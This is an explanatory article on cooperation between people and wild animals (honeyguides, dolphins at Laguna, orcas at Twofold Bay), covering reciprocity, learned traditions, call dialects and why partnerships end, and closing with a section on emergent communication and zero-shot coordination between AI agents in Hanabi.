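Lloyd-Jones, St Clair and colleagues (2022), in *When wax wanes*, set camera traps at 26 harvested nests in Niassa where hunters had left piles of 0.1 to 1.5 kilograms of comb, as the Yao normally do. Over a total of 89 days, the cameras recorded nine other species eating the wax, five of them not previously known to eat it. The main competitors were yellow baboons, honey badgers and Meller's mongooses. Civets came often but were messy eaters and finished the wax at only two sites.

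The researchers had two opposing hypotheses. Competitors might take so much wax that honeyguides no longer gained from guiding, or they might eat mainly what latecomers would otherwise have had, which would favor guiding over arriving late. To illustrate the second with invented numbers, suppose guiding takes effort worth 2 units of wax. With no other species around, the guide eats 4 units and a latecomer eats 3, so the guide nets 2 and the latecomer nets 3. If baboons reduce the guide's share to 3 and the latecomer's to 0.5, the guide nets 1 and does better than the latecomer, though both birds eat less than before.

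The results supported the second hypothesis. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues conclude that competitors probably limit what late-arriving honeyguides can eat, which favours birds that arrive early. But they inferred this from which animals fed and when, and didn't remove competitors to see whether the birds guided less. The conclusion may not apply where hunters burn the wax, since that leaves little for baboons or birds to eat.

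It also depends on the bird that arrives early being the guide, and researchers need marked birds to establish that. Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, fitted honeyguides in Niassa with coloured leg rings and recorded 180 encounters with 91 individuals. They counted an encounter as scrounging if a bird approached the hunters without guiding, turned up during a harvest or came to feed at a nest it had not guided anyone to.

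Individual honeyguides appeared to switch between guiding and scrounging rather than always being honest or always cheating, although with only about two encounters per bird, the study could have missed moderate differences in habit. Birds with longer legs scrounged more, perhaps because they can push others aside, and the lightest females rarely guided.

The researchers also identified the guide on 23 hunts, then trapped the birds that came to the wax and noted whether the guide arrived first. Guiding gave a bird better access to the wax. The first bird to arrive can take the pale, pure wax that honeyguides like best, so arriving early is worth more than getting an equal share of the pile.

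This advantage rewards guiding even if no one identifies or punishes scroungers. Scrounging also limits itself, because when fewer birds guide, there are fewer harvests to scrounge from. The same birds both guide and scrounge, so if guides are scarce, plenty of others could take over.

### How much of this is reciprocity

Nobody has demonstrated strict reciprocity between people and honeyguides. That would require evidence that a bird guides a particular hunter, or hunters at a particular place, because they rewarded it before, and stops when they don't. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Birds guide Hadza hunters who burn wax, they often go unrewarded in Niassa, and they probably seldom meet the same hunter twice.

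Self-interest is enough to explain the bird's cooperation. Suppose a bird loses *c* by guiding, gains *b* from eating the wax, and has a probability *p* that a hunt will leave wax within its reach. Guiding then benefits the bird on average when *pb* is greater than *c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*. The condition for reciprocity has the same form, but with *w*, the chance of meeting the same partner again, in place of *p*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a bird could guide a different stranger every day and still gain, as long as more than one hunt in three left it some wax, so it would not need to recognise or remember anyone.

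Nobody has measured *b*, *c* and *p* together for the birds, but the separate findings are consistent with stable cooperation. In Niassa, about three in four guided hunts reach a nest. Lloyd-Jones found that neither side appears to lose much from a failed hunt and that the rate of cooperation there stayed steady from 2017 to 2022. A honeyguide's preference for the local call may also be a loose kind of partner choice. But the call identifies people who open nests, whether or not they share, since the Hadza whistle attracts birds too.

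The hunters' side looks more like reciprocity, at least by their own account. Nearly half of the hunters in Eswatini said they leave wax in return for the bird's help, and more than half said they do it to be guided again. But the bird that eats the wax may next lead somebody else, so some of the benefit of leaving it goes to other hunters. Custom, fear of snakes and the low value of wax to the hunter may all matter more than any expected return from that bird.

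Fishers and dolphins need reciprocity even less, since each gains mostly from what the other does to feed itself. Fishers choose among dolphins and tolerate losing a few fish from their nets, but there is no comparable evidence that a dolphin avoids a fisher who has kept too much.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations for honeyguides. Researchers would randomly decide whether hunters left wax or removed all of it, then follow marked birds to see whom they guided next. If a cheated bird became less willing to guide only the hunter who had cheated it, it would be reciprocating, but if it became less willing to guide anyone, it would have learned that guiding people goes unrewarded.

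## How each side learns its part and local traditions form

A honeyguide that stops guiding people after many unrewarded hunts may have learned only that guiding them brings little wax. To learn this, it doesn't have to know that a hunter meant to cheat it, or that hunters have intentions at all.

### What the animals need to be able to do

To work with people, an animal has to tolerate being near them and find food that they can't find. It also has to connect its own actions, or a person's, with the food it gets. A honeyguide must also be able to tell a honey hunter's call from other sounds.

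Researchers have tested only some of these abilities. Isack and Reyer's repeated hunts are good evidence that honeyguides remember where nests are, and the playback experiments show that the birds tell calls apart. Researchers can only infer that the animals learn to connect an act with its reward, because nobody has followed a wild honeyguide or dolphin while it acquired the skill. Dolphins at Laguna hunt more actively after a well-timed cast, which fits such learning but doesn't prove it.

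Cram and colleagues write in their survey that the mechanisms behind the animals' behaviour, including what makes them tolerate people, are poorly understood. In some mammals, sociability varies with the activity of genes for certain hormone receptors, but nobody knows whether this is true of the animals that work with people.

Cram and colleagues also think that cooperation requires flexible thinking. They point out that dolphins and orcas have some of the largest brains for their body size among non-human mammals, and that wolves can respond to human gestures without training. This is weak evidence, because cooperation may not depend on these traits.

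None of the known partnerships requires the animal to understand what people intend. The learners in the urn model reached a shared code just by repeating whatever had worked. A honeyguide that led someone to a snake as punishment for cheating it would seem more like it was responding to that person's motives, but *To Bees or Not to Bees* found that a lapse in the bird's memory better explains such hunts. Dolphins may well understand more about people than this, but fishing with them doesn't prove it.

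### How people learn

In Cram and colleagues' survey, honey hunters in Kenya and Cameroon and fishers in Brazil and Myanmar mostly said they learned from their fathers, though some learned from other older relatives or friends. They learn rules as well as skills, and many of these communities have taboos against killing or cheating the animal.

Boys in Eswatini learn to hunt honey mainly from each other. Nhlabatsi and colleagues interviewed 80 honey hunters, 61 of whom had gone on their first hunt by the age of 15. Nearly all had watched other people and been taught by them, and most of these had learned from friends, brothers or cousins. Only seven of the 38 hunters whose fathers hunted honey had learned from their fathers. When 76 hunters were asked where they got their calls, 47 named peers, 25 named adults, and four said they had made up their own.

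Nhlabatsi and colleagues think that learning from peers helps explain why honey hunters in Eswatini use so many different whistles even though the country is small, since each boy has many people to copy. They also suggest that hunters who don't depend on honey are under less pressure to settle on the most effective call. Both ideas rest on a comparison with places such as Niassa, which differ from Eswatini in many other ways.

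Even so, local habits form. In one community, six of the eight hunters interviewed whistle on hollowed-out fruits. In the north-east, eleven hunters from five communities play flutes made from plastic pipe, which have largely replaced antelope horns and plant stems.

Learning from relatives may matter more at Laguna. For *The ability of artisanal fishers to recognize the dolphins they cooperate with*, da Rosa, Hanazaki and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 fishers there between 2008 and 2011, 20 of whom had learned to fish with their parents. The researchers showed each fisher eight to ten photographs of dolphins' fins and asked for the animals' names. Fishers said they recognised a typical dolphin about 63% of the time, but they often gave the same dolphin different names. Pairs of fishers who had seen at least three of the same photographs agreed on average only 13% of the time.

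Da Rosa and colleagues found that fishers who had learned from relatives agreed with other fishers about names more often than those who had learned alone or from unrelated fishers. Age and dependence on fishing made no clear difference. Nhlabatsi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that fishers taught by relatives make better partners for dolphins, but it did not measure catches.

The low agreement also casts some doubt on how precisely fishers choose their partners. They classify dolphins as "good" or "bad" by how often the animals work with them, but they may often mistake one dolphin for another. The test may have been harder than recognising dolphins at the beach, though, because a photograph of a fin doesn't show how the animal moves.

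### How honeyguides learn

Honeyguides start with an innate urge to guide, which can strengthen or fade depending on how people respond, according to Spottiswoode and Wood. Guiding starts early; in their Tanzanian experiment, seven of the 34 birds that guided the team had immature plumage and were probably less than a year old.

Young honeyguides are reportedly less successful than adults at leading people to nests, and less responsive to human calls. This would fit with birds improving through practice, but they might also improve as they mature. People may also take young birds less seriously. When Nhlabatsi and colleagues showed hunters in Eswatini pictures of honeyguides, 66 of 76 recognised the adult but only 37 recognised the juvenile. Not recognising juveniles by sight may matter little in the bush, where hunters rely mainly on the bird's call.

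A honeyguide could learn the local call entirely by trial and error. If it approached all kinds of human sounds and found wax more often after a trill, it would come to prefer the trill. It could also learn by watching other honeyguides, and it would have plenty of chances. *Guides and cheats* estimates that in Niassa, about 24 honeyguides are within earshot of a calling hunter during a typical hunt. Many birds, including young ones, gather at harvests to eat leftover wax.

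In the same study, 69 of the 180 encounters with identified birds involved guiding and 111 involved scrounging, so a bird that could learn from both would have roughly 2.6 times as many occasions to learn as one that learned only by guiding. Cram and colleagues suggest that hunters who leave enough wax for latecomers may give inexperienced birds a chance to learn how to guide. They found no sign that younger birds scrounge more, but all the birds in the study were at least about a year old and may already have learned.

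This evidence doesn't show that honeyguides copy each other. In 2023, Spottiswoode and Wood called the idea plausible but untested, and it was still unconfirmed in early 2026. Jessica van der Wal, who studies the birds at the University of Cape Town, told Live Science (*In the search for bees, Mozambique honey hunters and birds share a language*) that her group thinks they learn from one another and is investigating it. *Villagers in Mozambique talk to birds to help them hunt* (Discover Wildlife) lists how the birds learn as one of the team's next research questions.

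Researchers could test whether the birds learn calls socially by teaching a few marked birds that an invented call leads to wax, while others only watch. If the watchers then answered the call more readily than birds that had seen nothing, they would have learned it from the trained birds.

### How dolphins learn

Dolphins at Laguna probably learn to work with fishers, since the practice is too recent to have evolved there. The Max Planck Society describes the practice as a tradition that generations of both fishers and dolphins have passed on.

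The evidence that dolphins pass on cooperative fishing is much weaker than the evidence that fishers do, since fishers can say who taught them. In their survey, Cram and colleagues describe observations of calves learning from their mothers in Brazil and Myanmar as preliminary. They also argue that social learning from mothers and peers is the simplest explanation for distinctive habits that persist in one group of dolphins over generations.

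That argument is reasonable, but a calf that follows its mother to the fishing beach could also learn on its own, by practising there, that fish are easier to catch near nets. Calves could also inherit genes that make them bolder around people. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow calves with similar access to the beach and compare the calves of cooperative mothers with the calves of other mothers.

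Bottlenose dolphins elsewhere learn ways of catching food from each other. In Shark Bay, Australia, some trap fish in large empty shells, a technique called shelling. The University of Bristol's *Shelling out for dinner* reports that researchers saw 42 cases of shelling by 19 dolphins between 2007 and 2018, out of more than 1,000 dolphins they identified. Young dolphins there typically learn to find food from their mothers, but shelling also spreads between peers. This makes social learning at Laguna more plausible, but it isn't evidence of how those dolphins learned to work with people.

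Even less is known about how orcas and wolves learned to cooperate with people, though both can learn new ways of finding food from others of their kind.

### Dialects among honey hunters

If people copy their neighbours, their calls to honeyguides should vary from place to place, as accents do. Van der Wal, D'Amelio and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *Cooperative human signals to honeyguides form local dialects*, recording 131 honey hunters from 13 villages in Niassa.

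The hunters use two calls to attract birds and a quieter call when following one. These calls combine whoops, trills and grunts, sometimes with whistles. According to the University of Cape Town, both the attracting and following calls differed more between villages that were farther apart. The habitat, including how well sound carries, didn't explain the differences.

One hunter from the village of Mbamba travelled with van der Wal to Gomba, 100 kilometres away, and was surprised by how people there called the birds and harvested honey. Nhlabatsi and colleagues had written in 2025 that hunters in northern Mozambique had converged on a single, highly effective call. The newer recordings suggest that they have done so only locally.

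Honey hunters who moved to another village seemed to match their new neighbours' calls. Van der Wal's explanation to Mongabay was that the local call probably brings in the most honey. But people also pick up local habits to fit in, so the match doesn't show that the birds' response made them change. Either way, hunters seem able to change their calls after learning to hunt.

All these findings are about people. Cooperation with the birds still works across the reserve, even though the calls differ. Van der Wal suggests that each honeyguide has a small enough range to meet hunters from only one or two villages, whose calls are similar. The birds may therefore learn their local dialect, or they may treat all the versions as the same call. Van der Wal compares the dialects to different pronunciations, which suggests they differ much less than the trill and whistle used in the earlier playback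 experiment. Playing the Gomba call to birds near Mbamba, and the Mbamba call to birds near Gomba, would show whether honeyguides notice the difference.

Philipp Heeb, a researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested to Live Science that if honeyguides prefer the local call, hunters have a reason to keep using it, which limits how far the call can drift. Live Science's introduction went further than both his suggestion and the evidence, with the claim that the birds appear to drive the dialects.

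### Cultural coevolution

Heeb's suggestion is part of a broader hypothesis called *cultural coevolution*, in which learned traditions in two species shape and reinforce each other. This resembles the coevolution of flowers and bees, except that habits pass between individuals through learning instead of genes.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 60% of the hunters in a village trill and 40% whistle. The birds answer each call in proportion to how often they hear it, so a hunter who trills succeeds 60% of the time and one who whistles succeeds 40% of the time. Young hunters copy older ones in proportion to their success. The trill's share among young hunters is then

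0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69%.

In general, if a share *p* of one generation trills, the share in the next is

*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

The share of hunters who trill then rises from 69% to 84%, 96% and finally more than 99%. In a village where 40% trill at the start, the same process leads nearly everyone to whistle. Two villages with slightly different habits can therefore end up with different calls, even though neither call is better. If young hunters copied older ones at random, the shares would change only by chance.

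People could also produce this pattern without any help from the birds. If young hunters copy the call most adults use, each village will settle on one call. Contact between neighbouring villages would then make their calls more alike than those of distant villages. Cultural coevolution would predict these dialects, but they are not enough to confirm it.

Cultural coevolution requires that both sides learn their behaviour, that both learn socially, and that each side's habits affect how well the other does. The table shows how far the evidence supports each condition.

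| Condition | Honey hunters and honeyguides | Fishers and dolphins at Laguna |
|---|---|---|
| People learn their part from others | Shown by interviews | Shown by interviews |
| Animals learn their part | Urge to guide is innate; preference for the local call is probably learned | Probably learned |
| Animals learn from each other | Plausible but untested | Preliminary observations |
| Animals' habits affect people's success | Measured | Measured |
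| People's habits affect animals' success | Likely, but not fully measured | Likely, from indirect evidence |

Honeyguides that learned only by trial and error would still reinforce the hunters' tradition, as the birds in the invented example do. But they would have no tradition of their own, because each bird would have to discover the call for itself. Social learning would also let the birds adjust faster when hunters change their call. Spottiswoode and Wood point out that this would be especially useful where many honeyguides share a few hunters, since each bird gets few chances to work with a hunter directly.

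Even if the evidence met every condition in the table, it would show only that cultural coevolution is possible. To observe it, researchers would have to record a change in the hunters' call, a change in the birds' response, and then a further effect on what hunters do. None of these studies has followed a call long enough to do that.

### Why traditions help newcomers and exclude strangers

An established local call saves newcomers most of the work of learning. In the urn model, a fisher needed about eleven tries to become fairly reliable, even when the partner's behaviour was already fixed. A boy who copies his brother's call can use it on his first hunt, because the birds already answer it.

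A shared call also makes learning easier for young honeyguides. Mbamba has at least 20 professional honey hunters, and if each used a different call, a bird would have to learn all of them separately. With a common call, the bird can use what it learns from each successful hunt with any hunter nearby.

The same tradition puts strangers at a disadvantage. Cram and colleagues warn in their survey that a person or animal that tries to cooperate away from home may do so less efficiently or not at all. For example, a Yao hunter in Tanzania would have to learn to whistle before his skill at calling honeyguides was of much use.

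People can overcome this disadvantage by copying the locals, as hunters who move within Niassa seem to do. Nobody knows how quickly a honeyguide adjusts if it moves to an area with a different call, or whether older birds still can.

The disadvantage is probably smaller where partners accept a wide range of signals. In Eswatini, half of the hunters who whistle to a honeyguide as it guides them use the same whistles for their domestic animals, and the birds still lead people to bees. A stranger there might do well with almost any whistle. But no one has compared how honeyguides there respond to different whistles, so some may work much better than others.

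## Why partnerships end

A partnership between people and wild animals can end even if neither side cheats. Van der Wal and colleagues identify four things it needs: a motivated person, a motivated animal, a suitable environment, and knowledge and skills that fit together. Losing any one of them is enough to end it. In an invented example where each has a 90% chance of lasting a generation, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting is 0.9⁴, or 66%, for one generation and only 28% for three. Real requirements are not independent. When fish become scarce, for example, fishers also lose interest.

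### People who no longer need the honey

Interest in honey hunting is declining across parts of Africa. Members of van der Wal's team explain in The Conversation that sugar has become easier to get, more people keep bees, and more children receive a Western education. Hussein Isack noticed these changes in Kenya in the 1980s, and they have accelerated since.

A hunter may stop following honeyguides even when they are as helpful as ever. Suppose a morning's hunt yields honey worth 10 with a bird and 2 without one. If the hunter could earn 4 that morning from other work, he would still follow the bird. If he could earn 12, he would stop, even though the bird would still multiply his harvest by five. The better option has raised his *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well he would do if honeyguides did not exist.

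The birds have no such substitute for people. According to Mongabay's 2022 report, Isack has suggested that honeyguides could not get into 96% of bees' nests without human help. Without people, the birds can live on insects but lose most of their access to wax. Beekeeping may therefore help a village but harm the birds around it, so the team warns against promoting it indiscriminately. A formal model of people and AI, discussed later, deals with a similar imbalance.

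Honey hunting has declined unevenly. In 2022, a hunter named Gcina Dlamini told Mongabay that only four honey hunters were left in Lavumisa, his home town in southern Eswatini. A survey of four Awer villages in Kenya, published the same year, found only a handful of active honey hunters. Hunters there said that young people were busy with school or farming. But honey hunting was thriving in the Niassa reserve, where about 60,000 people live across 4.2 million hectares, far from most shops, and honey is an important food in hard times.

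These reports are better evidence of where few hunters remain than of how fast their numbers fell, because none includes repeated counts from the same place. Lavumisa may also not be typical of Eswatini. Nhlabatsi and colleagues later found 80 honey hunters to interview in the country, but their sample can't show whether the national number is rising or falling.

### Orcas that stopped coming to Twofold Bay

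In the 19th and early 20th centuries, orcas and whaling crews hunted together at Twofold Bay in south-eastern Australia. Accounts date the start to around 1830 or 1840, and a whaling overseer described the practice in his diaries in the 1840s. People knew up to 30 of the orcas individually and named many after Yuin whalers who had died. The orcas drove whales into the bay, and one would often swim to the river mouth where the whalers lived and leap or slap its tail until a crew rowed out. After the kill, the whalers anchored the carcass overnight so that the orcas could eat the tongue and lips, then hauled the rest ashore for its oil. People called this "the law of the tongue". Many of the crew were Indigenous, regarded the orcas as reincarnated elders, and refused to let anyone on the boats harm them.

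The partnership between the whalers and the orcas ended in 1926. By then whales had become scarce, petroleum had replaced whale oil for many uses, and most of the orcas had stopped coming.

According to many accounts, settlers drove the orcas away by killing two of them. Mongabay reports only that the killings "may" have prompted the pod to move to safer and more productive feeding grounds. According to historical accounts, one of the killings happened in 1901, when somebody stabbed an orca stranded on a beach. Only seven of the pod returned the next year, and only a few males after that.

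The timing fits the idea that the killing frightened the orcas away, but it is a single coincidence. Norwegian whalers may instead have killed the rest of the pod at Jervis Bay, farther up the coast, or the orcas may have left because they could no longer find enough whales. Mongabay's phrase "more productive" is consistent with a food shortage, since orcas might leave a dangerous place sooner if it also held little food. Confirmed sightings of the missing orcas elsewhere after 1901 would show that they had left rather than died, but not why they left.

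The killings may have driven most of the orcas away, but they didn't end the partnership on their own, because whalers went on hunting with the few that remained for about another 25 years. The scarcity of whales and the falling demand for oil are better-established causes, and they would probably have ended the whaling even if the whole pod had stayed.

If the attacks on orcas did matter, they show how an outsider can ruin a partnership. The whalers had kept their side of the arrangement, but an orca that learned to avoid people in general, and not just the person who had attacked its companion, would have avoided the whalers too.

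Another story concerns Old Tom, the best known of the orcas. In the mid-1920s, John Logan, a neighbour of the whalers, feared that a storm would carry off a carcass and tried to tow it ashore before Old Tom had eaten. Old Tom seized the rope and reportedly lost teeth in the struggle. He died in 1930, possibly of starvation. Logan's attempt clearly breached the law of the tongue, but it came too late to explain why the other orcas disappeared.

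### Places where people and animals can't meet

Some honey hunters still want to hunt but have lost access to the land. Many African nature reserves don't allow people to live or gather food in them. The Conversation describes this as a loss for honeyguides too, since the birds inside have nobody to open bees' nests for them. Niassa is also a protected area, but people live there and continue to hunt honey.

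Damage to the habitat can have the same effect. Some honey-hunting communities report fewer bees, often because of drought and deforestation. In Eswatini, forestry and sugarcane plantations have replaced much of the natural woodland, but bees have moved into the timber plantations. When van der Wal interviewed people there in 2022, they worried more about young people losing interest than about the environment.

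### How a shortage of mullet could end the fishery at Laguna

At Laguna, the food itself may run short. Cantor and colleagues found that dolphins worked with fishers less often in 2016–2018 than in earlier survey periods, and that the fishers had fewer years of experience with dolphins. Mullet also seemed to be declining, probably because fleets across southern Brazil catch too many. The team built a computer model to work out what could happen next. Each year, the model goes through the same steps:

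1. The chosen scenario sets the supply of mullet.
2. The mullet supply and the fishers' willingness to take part determine how often fishers and dolphins work together.
3. Dolphins that work with fishers more often are more likely to survive, because they spend less time among illegal nets.
4. Young dolphins join the adult population, and some adults start or stop cooperating.
5. The number of dolphins that cooperate affects how willing fishers are to take part the next year.

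A shortage of mullet can start a feedback loop that adds to its direct harm. With fewer joint hunts, more dolphins die in nets. Fishers then have fewer partners and less reason to come to the beach, so joint hunts become even rarer.

For the link between mullet and joint hunting, the researchers fitted a curve to eight years of data. If *C* is the industrial fleet's mullet catch for a given amount of fishing, the frequency of interaction is

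*F* = 1/(1 + *e*^(1.67 − 0.001*C*)).

With these rounded coefficients, a catch of 700 units gives a joint hunting frequency of about 27%, and a catch of 350 gives 21%, so halving the catch reduces it by only about a quarter. A catch of zero still gives 16%, which is unrealistic. The curve alone would not end the partnership, so the forecast probably depends heavily on how quickly the fishers in each scenario lose interest.

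The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times over 100 years. They then added two remedies to the worst case, separately and together.

| Scenario | Mullet | Fishers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Supply stays constant | Stay keen | Dolphin numbers stay constant |
| Current trend | Slow, steady decline | Become less keen | More non-cooperative dolphins die in nets, but cooperation still protects the others |
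| Worst case | Stocks crash | Quickly give up | Partnership lost within 40 to 60 years |
| Worst case with one remedy | Stocks crash | Incentives to continue, or removal of illegal nets | Partnership still lost |
| Worst case with both remedies | Stocks crash | Incentives to continue and removal of illegal nets | Partnership survives |

Besides direct payments, the incentives could include government support and better infrastructure, both of which the researchers mention. In Scientific American's *A Famed Dolphin-Human Fishing Partnership Is in Danger of Disappearing*, Cantor also suggests that buyers could pay more for fish caught with dolphins. It makes sense that neither remedy is enough alone, because removing nets protects dolphins but gives fishers no reason to stay when catches fall, and incentives for fishers don't remove the nets.

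Cantor also told Scientific American that joint fishing might disappear in 50 to 60 years "if things continue the way they are". This is more pessimistic than the study, which predicts that the practice will disappear within 40 to 60 years only if mullet stocks crash.

#### What the forecast assumes

In the model, cooperative dolphins survive at higher rates because they often work with fishers. If they survive mainly because they already lived near the beach, a decline in joint fishing would kill fewer of them than the model predicts. The population also stayed at about 55 dolphins through the 12 years of surveys to 2018, even as joint fishing declined. The effect may take longer to appear, but so far the counts don't confirm that less joint fishing means more dolphin deaths.

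The evidence on mullet is also limited. Industrial catches cover the whole region and may not reflect how many fish reach the lagoon. The researchers' fitted trend shows catches falling by about 32 units a year if the data start in 2007, but by only about 7 if they start in 2000. With eight years of data, joint fishing and mullet could have declined together for separate reasons.

The model also keeps constant the rate at which young dolphins join the adults. Its remedies are assumed to work, so fishers who receive incentives keep fishing with dolphins at the normal rate, no matter how little they catch. The result therefore shows what would happen if the incentives worked, but not how large they would have to be.

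Finally, the researchers counted how many runs ended with the dolphins dying out. A partnership can end much earlier, because the animals can survive but stop cooperating. Mongabay reports that cooperation has stopped in three other Brazilian dolphin populations. Nobody knows why, though Cantor and his colleagues suspect a combination of fewer mullet, less interest among fishers and the deaths of important dolphins.

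### The Brazilian fishery since 2023

Fishers and dolphins still work together at Laguna, but only a few people take part. Between 33 and 100 of the 3,375 registered artisanal fishers do so regularly, according to *Parecer nº 86/2026* (Souza, 2026), an opinion written in February for Brazil's cultural heritage council. About 60 dolphins live there, and 40 to 45% of them cooperate. At Tramandaí, between 8 and 14 dolphins cooperate.

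These figures show no sign of a collapse in the dolphin population. They also don't show whether joint fishing has declined further, because joint fishing declined before 2018 even though the population held steady.

Souza describes the practice as at imminent risk. The expert fishers are ageing, the work pays poorly, and the breeding stock of mullet is below a sustainable level. Lahille's bottlenose dolphin has been listed as critically endangered since October 2024, with an estimated 292 animals left in southern Brazil and Uruguay. *Parecer Técnico nº 563/2025/COTEC IPHAN-SC/IPHAN-SC*, by Cruz and Silva (2025), also identifies threats from chemical and noise pollution and from construction near the fishing sites, including a bridge and a sewage outfall.

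Fishers and their supporters have sought national heritage status for the practice since 2017. Souza argues that without federal recognition, the authorities have less power to protect it and less obligation to consult fishers before making decisions that affect it. A documentary from the research for the application opened a film festival in southern Santa Catarina in November 2026 (Marcelino, 2026, *Filme sobre tradição de Laguna será exibido em festival de cinema ambiental*).

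Heritage recognition alone may not be enough to preserve a partnership. Souza cites Mauritania, where cooperative fishing with dolphins collapsed under pressure from industrial fishing even though the area has been a World Heritage Site since 1989. Even small improvements can be difficult to make. Fishers at Laguna need a shelter from wind and rain while they wait for dolphins. The heritage institute's local office raised money to build one but, according to Cruz and Silva, couldn't get permission from the other bodies involved.

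### Skills that lapse on either side

In many parts of Africa, honeyguides still try to guide people who no longer know how to follow them. Older people may still know how but not teach younger people. Dlamini said some grandfathers in Lavumisa know about honey hunting but stay at home.

Less skilled hunters can also be worse partners for the birds. Dlamini leaves comb that contains bee larvae, and he says that a honeyguide becomes angry if an inexperienced hunter leaves it only honey. Van der Wal told Mongabay that honeyguides could become less willing to guide if people lose their expertise. Hunters would then find fewer nests and boys would have less reason to learn, which could worsen the decline. The birds' urge to guide may also fade if nobody follows them.

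Dolphins and orcas seem to have no innate urge to cooperate with people, so the loss of experienced animals is more serious for their partnerships, even if the population is stable. A young dolphin without cooperative companions might never discover that people with nets are useful. Caroba, thought to be the oldest of the dolphins that fished with people at Laguna, died in 2022 at about 50.

### Which losses people could reverse

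Hunters' loss of access to reserves is probably the easiest problem to fix, because managers can change the rules. Letting hunters back in would work best while some of them still remember how to follow a honeyguide.

Substitutes are harder to undo, and nobody would want to take away people's sugar to help honeyguides. But people can have other reasons to take part. Boys in Eswatini hunt honey mainly for fun. Kauan, a 17-year-old fisher at Tramandaí quoted by Cruz and Silva, fishes with dolphins because he loves it, not because he needs to. A partnership can survive a substitute if enough people enjoy it or value it as part of their culture, though they may take part less often than people who depend on the food.

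A shortage of fish is reversible if the stock recovers while both partners are still there. Brazil limits mullet fishing. Sanabia (2026), in *Suspenden pesca de tainha en Brasil*, reports that in June the government suspended fishing with nets hauled onto the beach, after catches reached 90% of the year's quota. A quota can fill up in a good year, so the suspension isn't evidence that the stock is shrinking. Such limits can help Laguna only if they are strict enough and cover the fleets that take the most fish.

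Trust may be the hardest thing to restore, because people can't explain to an orca that the danger has passed. No one knows whether orcas would ever have returned to the whalers at Twofold Bay. Orcas still visit the area, and people saw three pods there in one week in 2010, but Australia no longer allows whaling, so the partnership has no purpose.

Lapsed skills can return. Cruz and Silva report that fishing with dolphins has recently resumed at the mouth of the Araranguá River, between Laguna and Tramandaí. Dolphins there may have learned the practice afresh, or others may have brought it from a site where it never stopped. In that second case, protecting the remaining sites would also protect the chance of reviving others. Comparing photographs of dolphins' fins from Araranguá, Laguna and Tramandaí could show whether any dolphins had moved to Araranguá.

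## How AI agents form shared signals and conventions

Two AI agents can acquire a code much as the dolphin and the fisher did in the urn example, by repeating whatever has brought both a reward. Researchers call this *emergent communication*. Each agent is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The agents receive a reward only when they succeed together, and the training program then adjusts the numbers in both networks to make the actions that led to the reward more likely.

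### Codes that strangers misread

Many experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints, each showing which of the partner's cards share a colour or a number. Playing three cards out of order ends the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that good strategies often rely on arbitrary signals. For example, a hint about blue cards could mean "play your newest card" if both players interpret it that way.

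Agents usually learn such codes through *self-play*, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents separately with the same self-play method. The agents averaged 24 points with their training partners but only 2.5 when paired with agents from other training runs, a test called *cross-play*. One agent had learned to hint at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

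Both codes worked well for the pairs that had learned them. Self-play can't reveal the problem, because the two sides of the code always change together.

### Ten levers

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on conventions first. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they get a payoff only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

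A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1.0 every time. A stranger trained the same way has probably settled on a different one of the nine. The table shows what two strangers earn on average if both follow the same rule.

| Rule that both players follow | Chance of a match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pull any lever at random | 1 in 10 | 0.099 |
| Pull one of the 1.0 levers at random | 1 in 9 | 0.111 |
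| Pull the 0.9 lever | Certain | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only lever with that reward, so both players can pick it without agreeing beforehand. It would still be the better choice if its reward were 0.12, because guessing among the other nine levers gives an expected reward of only 1/9, or about 0.11.

The argument depends on the other player also thinking about how to match a stranger. A partner trained by self-play never pulls the 0.9 lever, so pulling it with that partner earns nothing. Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *s* and otherwise picks one of the other nine levers at random. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*s* on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − *s*)/9. The 0.9 lever is better once *s* exceeds about 0.11, so even a small chance that the partner reasons this way is enough.

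It also assumes that the nine equal levers have no features that both players would notice. Two people in front of a real row of levers might both pull the one on the far left. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a *focal point*, and it depends on the players' shared background.

### Training with shuffled labels

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, trains an agent to do without arbitrary labels. It works as follows:

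1. The designer lists the *symmetries* of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reordering the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, they are the 120 ways of reassigning the five colours.
2. Before each training game, the program picks a relabelling at random for each agent. One agent may see the blue cards as red while its partner sees them as green.
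3. The agents play, and the program translates their moves back into the real game.
4. The program rewards both agents for the joint result and adjusts their networks, as in ordinary self-play.

A code that depends on one particular colour now fails in most games, so training doesn't reinforce it. If *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) is the average score when the two players follow strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂, self-play maximises *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), while other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over all relabellings *φ*. If both players' strategy is to pull the third 1.0 lever, relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, so the average is 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still scores 0.9.

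In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. The best version, which also trained agents to predict which of their own cards they could safely play, averaged 22.1 in cross-play.

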